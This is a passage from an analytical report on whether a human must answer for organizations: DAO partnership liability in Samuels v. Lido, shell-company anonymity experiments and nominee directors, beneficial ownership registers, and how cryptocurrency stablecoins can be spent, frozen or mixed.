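Samuels had a harder time finding Lido's founders. One lived in Cyprus, another lived in the Cocos (Keeling) Islands, a remote Australian territory, and the third's whereabouts were apparently unknown. After losing money on his tokens, Samuels sued Lido in December 2023, alleging that it should have registered them as securities. He also sued four investment firms as its partners.

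Lido didn't respond at first. In June 2024 the judge, Vince Chhabria, allowed Samuels to notify it in other ways and deemed it served, according to the *Notice of Court Order and First Amended Complaint in Samuels v. Lido* on Lido's forum. A proposal to the token holders, *Appoint Entity to Respond to Pending Class Action Litigation Against Lido DAO*, warned that a default might bring orders like those against Ooki, and that the investment firms might defend themselves in ways that harmed Lido. The holders approved the proposal, according to Goverland, a site that tracks DAO decisions. A company called Dolphin CL then appeared in court, presumably because of the vote, although it seemed to disclaim any connection to Lido.

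Dolphin argued that nobody could sue Lido because it was only software. Chhabria rejected this argument in November 2024. The complaint described an organization that made decisions by vote, kept a treasury and had hired more than 70 people, and he did not think an autonomous program would do these things. He held that Samuels had adequately alleged a partnership. Whether each investment firm was a partner depended on what the firm had done.

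| Firm | What the complaint alleged | Could the claim proceed? |
|---|---|---|
| Paradigm | Bought 100 million tokens, guided Lido's development and contributed code | Yes |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Bought $70 million of tokens and announced that it would take part in governance | Yes |
| Dragonfly | Bought $25 million of tokens, then voted for Lido to sell it more | Yes, but a closer call |
| Robot Ventures | Joined other buyers in purchasing 30 million tokens | No |

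Samuels knew where to find Robot Ventures, and the *Amended Complaint* (2024) gave its headquarters as San Francisco. He lost his claim against the firm because he hadn't alleged that it did anything except buy tokens. He needed evidence of a firm's influence as well as its identity, and Lido and its investors had published much of that evidence themselves. A firm that had voted from an anonymous address and kept quiet would have been much harder to sue.

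Chhabria's test is narrower than the one in the bZx case, where holding a token was enough. Winston & Strawn's *DAOs Watch Out* (2024) notes that not all courts accept the broader view. That view would have had the odd result of making Samuels a partner in the business he was suing, because he held tokens himself. Chhabria's test avoids this by looking for people with enough influence to help run the business. He left open the possibility that later evidence would show a wider partnership, perhaps including everyone who had voted.

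Miles Jennings, general counsel of the crypto arm of Andreessen Horowitz, which was a defendant, complained that even posting in a forum could now make someone liable for what other members did, according to DL News. The ruling doesn't go that far. The firms that stayed in the case had bought large stakes and had either offered to help run Lido or already done so. Jennings has a stronger point about uncertainty, because an ordinary member can't tell how many votes or suggestions would make them liable. Cautious members would stop voting, which would leave control with fewer people, who would be easier to identify as partners.

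The Lido case hasn't settled who must pay. *Key Crypto Class Action Trends And Rulings In 2025* (Donoho, 2025) reports that in September 2025 the court refused to send the case to private arbitration because the defendants had litigated for too long before asking. A federal appeals court refused a similar request the next month in *Houghton v. Polychain Alchemy*, another suit over a DAO's tokens.

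Plaintiffs can also fail at the outset. In autumn 2026 a New York federal judge dismissed a suit over the LIBRA cryptocurrency after defendants argued, among other things, that the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the trading platform Meteora was an entity they could sue. But Protos' *Burwick Law loses LIBRA lawsuit against Hayden Davis* reports that the judge dismissed the suit mostly because the plaintiffs hadn't met specific legal requirements, so the dismissal doesn't establish that such platforms are immune.

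### Registering to get the protection back

A DAO can avoid the partnership rule by registering. JD Supra's *DAO or Dare* mentions laws in Wyoming and Utah that allow this. Wyoming's 2021 law treats a DAO as a type of LLC and gives its members the usual protection. In return, the DAO must have a registered agent in the state, declare in its filing that it is a DAO, and identify the programs that help run it. The filing doesn't have to list every token holder.

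In 2024 Wyoming added the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association, which protects its members without requiring a formation filing. It needs at least 100 members and a nonprofit purpose. It can run a business but can't pay the profits as dividends. The three in Ohio couldn't form one by themselves. Dividing their tokens among a hundred AI agents presumably wouldn't help, because the law treats those agents as tools rather than members.

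The Marshall Islands, which competes for this business, passed a law in 2022 that also lets a DAO become an LLC. As in Wyoming, the DAO needs a local registered agent. A plaintiff suing any of these LLCs would know where to send the papers, unlike the CFTC when it sued Ooki, but the LLC might have very little money.

Many DAOs instead set up an ordinary foundation or company to deal with the outside world. A landlord wants a tenant that owes the rent, and an employee wants an employer that owes the wages. A program can pay both, but it can't be a party to a lease or employment contract, whereas a foundation can sign them through its directors. The foundation can also open a bank account, because it has people the bank can identify.

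Lido's *Recap* (2026) describes such an arrangement. Fees go into the DAO's treasury, token holders decide how to spend it, and foundations funded by grants from it publish annual accounts. The DAO can also intervene in the foundations in defined circumstances. The foundations give outsiders someone to contract with, while the holders keep control of the money. But this may not protect the holders, because control over a business and its money is part of what made Paradigm and the others look like partners.

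### What a DAO can do without a named person

A DAO can collect fees in cryptocurrency, lend or invest them, issue tokens and pay anyone willing to accept them, all on a blockchain. Lido takes in roughly $50 million a year from services of this kind.

But Lido's history shows how often such a business needs people. When its supporters wanted exchanges to list its token, a named employee answered the exchanges' questions. Many exchanges expect a token's issuer to help with their checks. Lido also depended on staff to promote it on social media and on a company that could hire lawyers to defend it in court.

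Suppose the three in Ohio dissolved their LLC and ran the health service as a DAO. Customers could pay in cryptocurrency, and a program could pass the money on to whoever supplied the computing power. The three would hold most of the tokens and make the decisions, so they would be partners under either court's test. Selling tokens to thousands of strangers would, under Chhabria's approach, protect the strangers more than it protected the three. A small group is therefore badly placed to avoid liability by using a DAO, because the fewer people run it, the easier it is to prove each person's role in running it.

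Giving the tokens to AI agents wouldn't leave the organization without answerable members either. A court would probably treat an agent's vote as the vote of whoever was using the agent. If one person's agents held every token, there might be no partnership, because a partnership takes at least two people. That person would then owe the debts as the sole owner of an unregistered business.

The three would have a better chance of avoiding payment if they had never revealed who they were. A judgment is hard to collect when the money is on a blockchain and nobody knows who holds the keys. That advantage would come from hiding, not from the DAO's legal status, and they would lose much of it if they rented an office or went to court to enforce a contract.

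On balance, the evidence from DAOs favors the view that some human must always answer for what an organization does. Courts have treated unregistered DAOs as groups that people can sue, and have let claims proceed against the people and firms that helped run them. This support is provisional, because none of these rulings ordered a token holder to pay. A final judgment that active holders owe nothing beyond what is in the DAO's treasury would count heavily against this view. So would a DAO that hired, rented and enforced its contracts for years without any identified person acting for it.

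## Whether identity checks find the real owner

A registered company gives investigators more information than an anonymous DAO, because someone's name must appear on its filings and bank account. The name helps only if it leads to the beneficial owner, the human who actually owns or controls the company. Governments leave most of the work of identifying that owner to private firms. Under international anti-money-laundering (AML) standards, banks and businesses that form companies for customers should run know-your-customer (KYC) checks.

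### Opening an account for a new company

If the three people in Ohio apply for an account for their LLC, the bank first establishes that the company exists. According to Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021) in *Behavioral Institutionalism*, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets AML standards, expects a bank to collect proof of incorporation, the company's internal rules, its registered address, and a verified copy of the beneficial owner's passport or other government photo ID. The owner can also visit the bank in person.

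Because each of the three owns more than 25 percent of the company, the bank must identify all of them, plus one person with significant responsibility for running it. If five people owned 20 percent each, none would reach the threshold, and the bank would have to identify only the person in charge.

The bank then compares the names with sanctions lists of people and companies it is not allowed to deal with. Software does this, and staff review the near matches because many innocent people share a name with someone on a list. The bank also gives the company a risk rating based on its country, industry and expected payments. Under FATF's "risk-based approach", riskier customers should face more questions, such as where their money came from.

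The bank monitors the account once it is open. Say the three told the bank to expect $20,000 a month from customers in Ohio. If $300,000 arrives from abroad and leaves the same day, the bank's software should flag it and an analyst should look for an explanation. If the bank suspects a crime involving $5,000 or more, it must generally send a suspicious activity report to FinCEN within 30 days. The report is not proof of a crime, but it gives investigators names, account numbers and payments. The bank must keep the supporting records for five years.

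### How a nominee gets through

An American bank must verify the identity of the people on the application, but it may generally take the customer's word that they own the company unless it has reason to doubt it. If a nominee presents a genuine passport and falsely claims to own the company, the bank therefore mostly checks her identity rather than her ownership.

In December 2009 Thai special forces seized a cargo plane in Bangkok with 35 tons of North Korean weapons on board, bound for Iran. SP Trading, a New Zealand company, had hired the plane. Its sole director was Lu Zhang, a 28-year-old cook at a Burger King in Auckland. A company-formation business called the GT Group had been paying her $15 for each document she signed, according to *Global Shell Games* by Findley, Nielson and Sharman. A New Zealand court convicted her on 74 counts of giving a false address, then released her because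 she plainly knew nothing about the weapons. New Zealand required the company to name a director but not an owner. When the book came out in 2014, nobody had identified the people behind the shipment.

So a human did answer for SP Trading, but she was the wrong one.

A chain of companies can have a similar effect without a nominee. If a company in a second country owned the LLC, and a company in a third country owned that one, tracing the owner would depend at each link on records kept by someone else, often under another country's law. Police powers usually stop at the border, and a court order can't produce a copy of a passport if nobody made one. One firm that sells companies assured a researcher that "no information is taken, so none can be given."

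Investigators therefore depend on whoever kept good records. The seller may have a certified copy of a passport, and the bank has the account application and payment history. The payments can help identify the person in control even if every name on the application is misleading, because that person will usually want to spend the money. A nominee may also remember who paid her, although Lu Zhang could lead officials only as far as the GT Group.

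Sharman's guest post, also called *Global Shell Games*, cites a 2011 study of 213 cases of large-scale corruption. In 150 of them, the culprits used shell companies, or more rarely trusts, to launder a total of $56.4 billion. Shell companies have no real business of their own, and most have a lawful purpose, such as holding property. All 213 cases came to light, so we can't use them to estimate how often a shell company hides its owner for good.

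### Asking 3,700 firms for an anonymous company

Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers in the Global Shell Games experiment, which they reported in 2012. They invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 company-formation firms in 182 countries. Every consultant wanted to limit his liability, pay less tax and keep his affairs confidential, and nearly all of them asked which identity documents the firm would need.

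A computer randomly chose which version of the email each firm got, so a large difference in the answers must come from the wording. In the plain version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. In another, he worked on government procurement in a country with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan. In a third, he was, for example, a Lebanese citizen in Saudi Arabia who advised Muslim charities, which matched official warning signs for terrorist financing. Other versions kept the consultant from the plain version but mentioned FATF's rules, warned of penalties or offered extra money for confidentiality.

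To meet the international standard, a firm had to ask for a certified or notarized copy of a government photo ID. In 48 percent of replies, firms did not meet that standard, and in 22 percent they asked for no identity documents at all.

Many firms never replied. Of all emails sent, about 8.4 percent in the international sample and 9.2 percent in a separate American sample produced an offer to provide a company without requiring ID. On average, a customer would have had to approach about 12 firms internationally, or 11 in the United States, to get one such offer.

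The table gives the results for the international sample, as percentages of all emails sent.

| Email | Offered a company with no ID | Demanded certified ID | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8.7 | 18.9 | 44.9 |
| Mentioned FATF's rules | 9.0 | 16.9 | 48.6 |
| Warned of penalties | 7.6 | 15.9 | 49.6 |
| Offered extra money | 6.0 | 14.2 | 49.9 |
| Corruption risk | 8.9 | 15.2 | 53.6 |
| Terrorism risk | 5.4 | 15.3 | 58.1 |

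The terrorism email was the only one in the table that made firms significantly less likely to offer an anonymous company. Even so, about one in 18 of these emails got such an offer. One American firm told this customer it could form the company anonymously for an extra $25.

The corruption email made almost no difference to the offers. Findley and colleagues add that firms that answered it were less likely to demand certified documents, but their counts barely support this. Firms demanded them in 211 of 616 replies to the plain email (34 percent) and 65 of 199 replies to the corruption email (33 percent). Most of the drop in the table comes from firms that didn't reply. The result is still bad for the risk-based approach, under which firms should have demanded more from the suspicious customer than from the harmless one.

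Emails that explained the law didn't raise compliance either, which suggests that ignorance wasn't the main problem. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) does report a later survey in which about 70 percent of firms that set up companies didn't know the global standards. Among American firms, offers without ID fell from 11.1 to 7.6 percent when the email said that the Internal Revenue Service enforced disclosure.

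Offering firms extra money cut demands for certified ID from 18.9 to 14.2 percent, which Findley and colleagues describe as evidence that customers can bribe some firms. But willingness to set up a company with no ID also fell, from 8.7 to 6.0 percent, a change small enough to be chance. The money seems to have made some firms less strict without making anonymous companies any easier to get.

### Rich countries did worse

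Firms in tax havens followed the rules best. A customer needed to approach about 25 of them to find one that asked for no ID, compared with 12 in developing countries and fewer than 8 in rich ones. No firm in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas offered to accept a customer without ID. American firms asked for no documents in 41.5 percent of their replies, compared with 16.5 percent in the international sample, and firms in Delaware, Wyoming and Nevada were among the least compliant.

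Allred and colleagues found a similar pattern in a narrower set of emails, all from harmless-looking customers. Firms demanded certified ID in response to 36.5 percent of emails in tax havens, 13.3 percent in rich countries and 9.6 percent in developing ones, so developing countries did slightly worse than rich ones on this stricter measure. The researchers suggest that FATF's pressure largely explains why tax havens did better, since they depend on selling companies and feared its blacklist.

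The ranking affects what governments can expect from better technology. Asking for a passport copy is cheap, and firms in much poorer countries did it at least as often as American firms. Findley and colleagues conclude that rich countries could have enforced the rule but were unwilling to.

### What an email reply can show

Nobody bought a company in this experiment, because signing for one in an invented name would have been a crime, so a firm that promised to skip the ID might still have asked for it before taking payment. Allred and colleagues think this is unlikely. In an earlier study, Sharman followed 45 firms to the last step, forming three companies in his own name, and none of the firms changed its requirements. A journalist from NPR, the American public radio network, bought two companies in 2012. The firm in Belize asked for identification and the one in Delaware did not, according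 to Good Authority's *For research, we pretended to be crooks and terrorists*.

Silence is harder to interpret, because ignoring a suspicious customer has the same effect as refusing him. The researchers wrote again to the silent firms under a new name, asking only whether they were still in business, and more than 90 percent ignored that message too. Most of the silence therefore had nothing to do with caution. Some of it did, because firms ignored the terrorism email 13 percentage points more often than the plain one, and only its wording can explain the difference.

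The larger limitation is that the results overstate how well the firms' checks identify the real owner. A firm counted as fully compliant if it asked for a certified passport copy, whether or not it would have noticed a forgery or a nominee. A nominee such as Lu Zhang could have supplied a genuine copy. The compliance rate measures how often a firm would have kept a record of somebody, so the share of companies that investigators could trace to the real owner must be lower.

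It also doesn't show how useful the company would have been. Without a bank account, an anonymous company can own property or sign a lease but can't do much ordinary business.

### Ten years of new rules

The researchers repeated the exercise in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 emails. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that 10 percent of these emails produced an offer that required no ID, up from 8.7 percent in the original round. Demands for certified ID fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent, while refusals rose from 10.5 to 14.5 percent. The two samples contained different firms, because some had closed and the later search was more thorough. The apparent decline in compliance may therefore not be real, but it would be hard to argue from these numbers that compliance had improved.

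The same paper draws on a database of financial secrecy laws in 61 jurisdictions from 1990 to 2015. By 2015, even the worst performers had stricter rules than most of the best had in 1990. The rules seemed to matter somewhat, since in 2010 their strictness accounted for about 17 percent of the variation in how well a country's firms complied. But firms in the United States complied far less than its laws would predict. Because the database ends in 2015, it can't provide a direct test of the 2020 round.

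FATF's own grades were worse predictors. Its rating of a country's rules on company ownership explained less than 4 percent of the variation in Allred and colleagues' results. Criminologist Peter Reuter calls the results of the whole effort against money laundering "somewhere between disappointing and wretched," according to the University of Maryland's *Banks' efforts to curb money laundering fail abysmally, says UMD criminologist*.

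### Asking the banks

Banks face much heavier penalties than the firms that sell companies, so they have more reason to be careful. To test how careful banks are, Findley, Nielson and Sharman formed real shell companies and asked banks around the world for accounts (*Banking bad?*, 2024). They formed 12 companies, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021). Lying to a bank in writing can be fraud, so the researchers used their real names and described real projects. They varied how risky the requests looked by forming companies in different places, from New Zealand to Papua New Guinea and the British Virgin Islands, and by adding sentences to the requests, such as a demand for secrecy.

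The 2021 draft of the study reports that 22.7 percent of 15,563 emails to about 5,000 banks and branches got a reply. When the researchers telephoned 95 of the banks that hadn't replied, they got through to fewer than a quarter of them.

The banks that replied treated most customers alike. They refused more often when a customer demanded secrecy or had a link to Pakistan, which the study used to represent terrorism risk. Companies from countries with a reputation for corruption got fewer replies, but the banks that answered were no more likely to refuse them or to ask for the owner's ID. The 116 scholars surveyed beforehand had expected much larger differences. Findley and colleagues explain the result by noting that staff in large organizations follow a standard script for new accounts, because nobody wants each employee to judge risk alone.

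The size of the customer also made no significant difference to how banks replied, whether the emails mentioned past business of $500,000, $3 million or $30 million. This counts against the arithmetic of de-risking, which implies that banks should prefer customers who bring in more money. It doesn't refute that reasoning, because even the smallest of these companies was much bigger than a new charity or the Ohio health service, and a bank that replies to a first email hasn't yet decided to keep an account for years.

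The researchers had trouble deciding what should count as compliance. Research assistants emailed banks on behalf of an owner, and many banks replied that they would need to see a passport but didn't say whose. A bank that checked only the assistant's passport would have confirmed her identity without learning who owned the company. Any system that relies on identity documents has this weakness, including the public registers that governments have since set up.

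### Three attempts at an ownership register

Under the Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in January 2021, most small companies in the United States had to tell FinCEN who their beneficial owners were and send an image of each owner's ID. Reporting began in 2024, and FinCEN expected about 32 million existing companies to file. The database was for law enforcement and, with the customer's consent, for banks. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States, so the requirement applied only to companies formed abroad that had registered to do business in a US state. Those companies no longer had to report their American owners.

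The exemption covers the kind of company that American firms in the experiments often offered to form without asking for ID. FinCEN's register would contain nothing about who was behind the Ohio group's Delaware LLC, so investigators would have to start with the registered agent's one human contact or find the company's bank.

A 2018 European Union directive opened member states' registers of company owners to the public, but the EU's Court of Justice struck down general public access in November 2022, in a case from Luxembourg. The court held that letting anyone look up an owner's details seriously intruded on privacy and went beyond what was strictly necessary. Luxembourg and the Netherlands promptly closed their registers to the public. A 2024 directive restored access for people with a legitimate interest, including journalists and campaigners who work on financial crime, and gave governments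 until July 2026 to provide it. It also requires the bodies that run the registers to check the information companies submit.

That second change may matter more, because a public register can be useless if it accepts whatever people type. Britain opened its register of owners to everyone in 2016 but for years verified none of the entries. Findley and colleagues found one owner named Mr Jesus Christ, listed as living in "Heaven," and another named Mr XXXXXX. Public access at least let outsiders notice these entries.

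Since November 18, 2025, people have had to prove their identity to form a UK company or become a director of one, according to Companies House (2025), the country's company registry. Existing directors and owners got a 12-month transition period. According to Hillier Hopkins' *Has Companies House ID verification worked?*, about 4.5 million of the 6 to 7 million people who must verify had done so, or between 64 and 75 percent. More than a million of them had verified before it became compulsory, according to Companies House.

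Early compliance was patchy. *Companies House and ECCTA*, by the corporate-services firm Law Debenture, reports that only 47 percent of directors had put their verification codes in their companies' annual confirmation statements, and that the share of companies filing the statement on time had dropped to 55 percent. Irwin Mitchell's *Identity verification* (2026) notes that Companies House had also changed the timetable for people who file on a company's behalf. On August 26, 2026, Companies House began contacting directors and owners who had not verified their identity, according to ICAEW's *Companies House cracks down on ID non-compliance*.

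Acting as an unverified director is an offense, and Companies House planned to move from reminders to enforcement after November 17, 2026. But Law Debenture's *Millions of directors still unverified* lists app faults and unrecognized foreign documents among the common reasons for rejection. These problems mostly affect honest people trying to comply.

Companies House (2026) measures success by the share of directors' and owners' appointments that meet the verification requirement. A nominee who verifies under her own name raises that share, so it doesn't show how often the checks find the real owner. British verification would have stopped Mr XXXXXX, but not Lu Zhang if she gave her true address. It might have made her conspicuous, though, because she was the director of scores of companies, and a register that ties every appointment to one verified person makes that easy to see.

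### Invented people and cheaper checks

Lu Zhang was a real person whom officials could find and question, but an invented person would give them less to investigate. Fraudsters create such people, called synthetic identities, by combining real and made-up details. In November 2024, FinCEN warned banks that reports of suspected deepfakes, meaning convincing images, video or audio made with AI, had increased since 2023. Some reports described fake identity documents that customers had used to try to get past a bank's checks. False identities have also helped North Korean remote workers get jobs at American companies. FinCEN based its warning on banks' own reports, so it covers only attempts that somebody noticed and can't show how many succeeded.

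Banks can use AI too. In 2018, American regulators encouraged them to try it for anti-money-laundering work and said that a failed pilot would not necessarily bring criticism. Project Aurora, a test on artificial payment data published in 2023 by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, compared machine learning applied to payments across many banks with fixed rules that each bank applied to its own customers. Machine learning found more laundering with fewer false alarms. Much of the gain came from pooling the data, which real banks would need legal permission to do.

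Whether AI helps fraudsters more than checkers depends on the kind of check. With a video call or a photographed passport, the bank judges whether something looks real. Suppose each fake application costs a fraudster $50 and one in 20 gets through, so an account costs $1,000. If AI cuts the cost of an application to $5, an account costs $100. To raise that back to $1,000, the bank would have to let through only one fake in 200, and stricter checks would also turn away more honest people. If 100 of 10,000 applicants were fakes, a system that caught 95 percent of them and wrongly flagged 2 percent of the honest applicants would stop 95 fakes and 198 honest customers.

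A check against the issuer's own records is harder to fool because it doesn't depend on how convincing a document or face looks. American banks can ask the Social Security Administration, with the customer's consent, whether a name, birth date and number match. An application in an invented person's name fails this check if the number belongs to somebody else, however realistic the photo. The check can't detect stolen details that match, or a nominee who applies under their own name.

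AI does little to help a fraudster who wants only a few companies. A human nominee already cost just $15 a signature, so using software instead saves little money. Careless firms were also not hard to find before AI. If each approach has a 10 percent chance of producing an offer with no ID, and the chances are independent, 20 emails give an 88 percent chance of at least one offer, and anyone could write that many in an afternoon. AI agents would help much more if the fraudster wanted hundreds of companies, because the agents could write to thousands of firms and keep track of the replies. Firms took about three to five minutes to answer each of the original emails, so answering 1,000 automated inquiries would take them 50 to 83 hours.

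AI helps identity checks most when the records already exist but there are too many for people to read. Software could cheaply pick out a cook who directs scores of companies, or 50 new companies whose owners share a telephone number. But somebody has to collect the records first and want to look. The firms that offered companies without ID had skipped a check that would have cost them almost nothing, so making it cheaper wouldn't persuade them to do it. The response to the mention of the Internal Revenue Service suggests that the prospect of enforcement might persuade them.

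This evidence weakens the view that a human must always answer, because the person investigators find may be a nominee or may never have existed. It fits better with the view that the gates burden the weak more than the strong, although here they favor dishonest customers more than rich ones. Honest directors struggle with an app while a nominee with a good passport gets through. This assessment could change if a new round of emails showed that British firms had almost stopped offering companies without ID, or if investigators provided evidence that verified names regularly led them to the people in control.

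## Whether cryptocurrency can replace a bank account

Cryptocurrency lets people hold money without a bank's approval. If no bank would take the Ohio group's LLC as a customer, the three and their AI agents could still collect payments in cryptocurrency. But they would have trouble spending it with people who expect dollars.

### What a wallet can do without permission

A wallet is software or a device that stores a secret key, which is a very long random number. The wallet calculates a public address from the key, and anyone can send cryptocurrency to that address. To spend the money, the wallet uses the key to sign an instruction to pay another address. The computers that keep the blockchain check that the signature is valid and that the address holds enough money. They don't check who signed, so an AI agent with the key can pay as easily as a human can.

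Creating a cryptocurrency wallet takes seconds, and one person can have thousands. But the holder has no bank to help her. If she loses the wallet's private key, she loses the money, and a thief who copies the key can spend everything.

Bitcoin and ether, the two largest cryptocurrencies, change in price from day to day, which makes them awkward for paying bills. A stablecoin is a token meant to keep the value of a currency, usually by having its issuer hold a dollar in reserve for each token. The two largest are USDT, issued by Tether, and USDC, issued by Circle.

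Nobody has to accept cryptocurrency as payment. The group's landlord and the Internal Revenue Service want dollars. Federal rules require employers to pay minimum wages and overtime in cash or something like a check. Ohio let businesses pay state taxes in bitcoin for about a year from late 2018, but a payment company converted the bitcoin to dollars before the state received the money.

### From a wallet to a landlord

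Suppose customers have paid the health service 2,000 USDC, which the three keep in their own wallet, and the LLC owes $2,000 in rent. To pay the rent, the LLC needs an off-ramp, a business that exchanges cryptocurrency for ordinary money.

Circle doesn't know who the three are at this point. Stablecoin issuers check the identities of customers who buy tokens from them or redeem tokens for dollars, but most holders got their tokens from someone else. Redeeming tokens with the issuer is also impractical for some small groups, since Tether has set a minimum of $100,000.

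The group would therefore sell its USDC on an exchange, which must run know-your-customer checks much like a bank's. Exchanges usually send dollars only to a bank account in the customer's own name, so a company without one could pass the checks and still be unable to get dollars to pay its rent.

It might instead find a payment processor that takes stablecoins from the tenant and sends dollars to the landlord. The landlord would be the processor's customer, so the processor would have to identify him, and it might also ask who was paying.

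| Step | Business involved | Whom it must identify |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving and holding the USDC | The issuer, which can freeze it | Nobody, unless the group deals with the issuer directly |
| Selling the USDC for dollars | An exchange | The LLC, its main owners and whoever controls it |
| Sending dollars to the LLC's account | The LLC's bank | The same people |
| Paying through a processor instead | The processor | The landlord, and sometimes the tenant |
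| Receiving the rent | The landlord's bank | The landlord |

A friend could sell the USDC through her own exchange account. The exchange would then have her name and not the owner's, which is the same problem that nominees cause for banks. If she did this regularly for other people, she might need a license.

### Licenses, names and a public record

In the United States, a business that exchanges or sends cryptocurrency for customers must generally register with FinCEN and get licenses from the states where it operates. Running one without the required license or registration is a federal crime with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. A small group doesn't need a license to spend its own money from its own wallet.

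FATF's "travel rule," which it extended to cryptocurrency businesses in 2019, also requires an exchange that sends tokens to another exchange to pass on the names and account details of the sender and the recipient. FATF lets countries exempt transfers below $1,000. The American threshold is $3,000, so a $2,000 rent payment would fall below it. The rule also doesn't cover a payment between two private wallets, because no business is involved that could collect the names.

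Investigators can still see such a payment, because every transfer on the blockchain is public. If an exchange knows which address a customer withdrew money to, investigators can follow the money from there. They can also work backward from an address that a suspect is known to use. But the blockchain contains no names, so a wallet's owner could stay anonymous if the wallet never dealt with an identified person or business.

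Courts have accepted this kind of evidence. Roman Sterlingov ran Bitcoin Fog, a mixer (a service that combines many users' money to hide who paid whom). The federal appeals court in Washington upheld his conviction, and Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the court found the forensic evidence linking him to the service reliable enough.

### Freezing a token without knowing its owner

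A stablecoin's issuer can stop a payment without knowing who is making it. The program that keeps track of USDT lets Tether block any address, and the tokens there can't move until Tether unblocks it. According to *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a guide by the law firm EMM Legal, Tether often blocks addresses at the request of law enforcement before any formal legal proceedings begin. Since December 2023, Tether has also had a policy of freezing wallets linked to names on the US sanctions list.

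In April 2026, Tether froze more than $344 million at two addresses after getting information from the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury's sanctions office. OFAC did not identify the addresses as belonging to Iran's central bank until the next day, according to The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack* (2026).

A much bigger freeze followed the October 29 theft from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets* reports that about $6.36 billion left Binance's wallets, most of it in about 20 minutes. Stablecoin issuers froze about $2.67 billion. Tether froze nearly $1.57 billion of this and Circle more than $800 million, according to CNA's *Binance says $2.54 billion in assets frozen as it probes security incident*.

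The attacker still held about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether, which no issuer can freeze. But others can sometimes freeze ether. The security council of Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, used its emergency powers to freeze 8,426 ether, equal to about 2 percent of the ether the attacker still had.

Tether said in April that its cooperation with law enforcement had led to freezes of more than $4.4 billion. By early November it put the total at more than 7 billion USDT, including the Binance money. Tether also says it has returned about 1.2 billion USDT to owners and law enforcement by issuing new tokens.

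Someone whose tokens Tether freezes by mistake may wait a long time to get them back. COINTURK's *Tether, dondurulan USDT'lerin 1,28 milyar dolarını yeniden ihraç etti*, a Turkish news report, describes a study by the blockchain analysis firm BitOK. The study found that Tether later released 19 percent of the USDT it froze on Ethereum in the year to May 2025, and 1.2 percent of what it froze there the following year, perhaps partly because those owners had had less time to object. These figures exclude replacement tokens, so they understate how much money people got back.

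To get replacement tokens, an owner must prove she owns the originals, which can take months or years. Tether's lawyers have brought up fees of up to 20 percent in some cases, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by COINTURK. If the group held 2,000 USDT instead of USDC and Tether froze it, a 20 percent fee would be 400 USDT, and a lawyer could easily cost more than the remaining 1,600. A company with $20 million frozen would have good reason to pay both the fee and a lawyer.

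### What the GENIUS Act requires

The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, is the first federal law written for stablecoins. It takes effect on January 18, 2027, or 120 days after regulators issue final rules if that comes sooner, according to the law-firm memo *GENIUS Act Ushers in Comprehensive Federal Regulation of Payment Stablecoins*.

An issuer must hold at least one dollar in reserve for each dollar of stablecoins. Counsel Stack's *Requirements for issuing payment stablecoins*, which reproduces the statute, lists the assets that count as reserves, beginning with cash and bank deposits the issuer can withdraw on demand. The issuer must publish the makeup of its reserves every month and may not pay interest to holders.

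The Act makes freezing a legal duty. An issuer must be able to obey lawful orders. U.S. Congress' *119th Congress Public Law 27* defines these to include final orders from a court or authorized federal agency to "seize, freeze, burn [destroy], or prevent the transfer of payment stablecoins." That definition doesn't stop Tether from acting earlier, on an informal request.

Issuers must also run anti-money-laundering programs. Foreign issuers must come from countries with similar controls, and the Treasury can revoke a foreign issuer's registration if it finds the issuer is helping people evade sanctions or launder money, according to Steptoe's *The GENIUS Act and Financial Crimes Compliance*.

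An issuer must identify its account holders, but the Act doesn't require it to identify everyone who holds its tokens. The three could still receive USDC from a customer without proving their identity to anyone. The Act would strengthen the government's power to stop them from spending it, but wouldn't give the government a new way to find out who they were.

### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash, a mixer on Ethereum, has no issuer to send an order to. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 10 ether, in a shared pool and keeps a secret code. Later she can withdraw the same amount to a new address by proving to the program that runs the pool that her code matches one of the deposits, without revealing which one. In 2020 the developers gave up the power to change these programs. Since then nobody has been able to turn a user away or switch the pools off.

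In August 2022, OFAC put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which made it illegal for Americans to use. The service's website went offline, and Circle froze the USDC at the listed addresses. Fewer people used the pools afterward, but the programs kept working for anyone who knew how to reach them without the website.

Six Tornado Cash users challenged the sanctions in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The sanctions statute lets the government block property in which a foreign person or group has an interest. In November 2024, the federal appeals court in New Orleans held that the pool programs weren't property, because nobody could control them or keep others from using them, so nobody could own them. The judges said Congress would have to fill any gap this left in the law. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list in March 2025.

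The ruling covers only programs that no one can alter, so a DAO whose members can vote to rewrite its programs couldn't count on the same protection.

Prosecutors had meanwhile charged the people who built the service. In August 2025, a jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the founders, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, but couldn't agree on two more serious charges. Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* describes these as conspiracies to launder more than $1 billion and to violate sanctions by continuing to operate Tornado Cash after August 2022. CryptoPotato's *DOJ Pushes for Retrial of Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm* quotes Storm's response that he faces prison "for a protocol I don't control."

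Storm is right about the pools, but the founders also provided the website that made them easy to use, and prosecutors argued that the founders could have changed the website.

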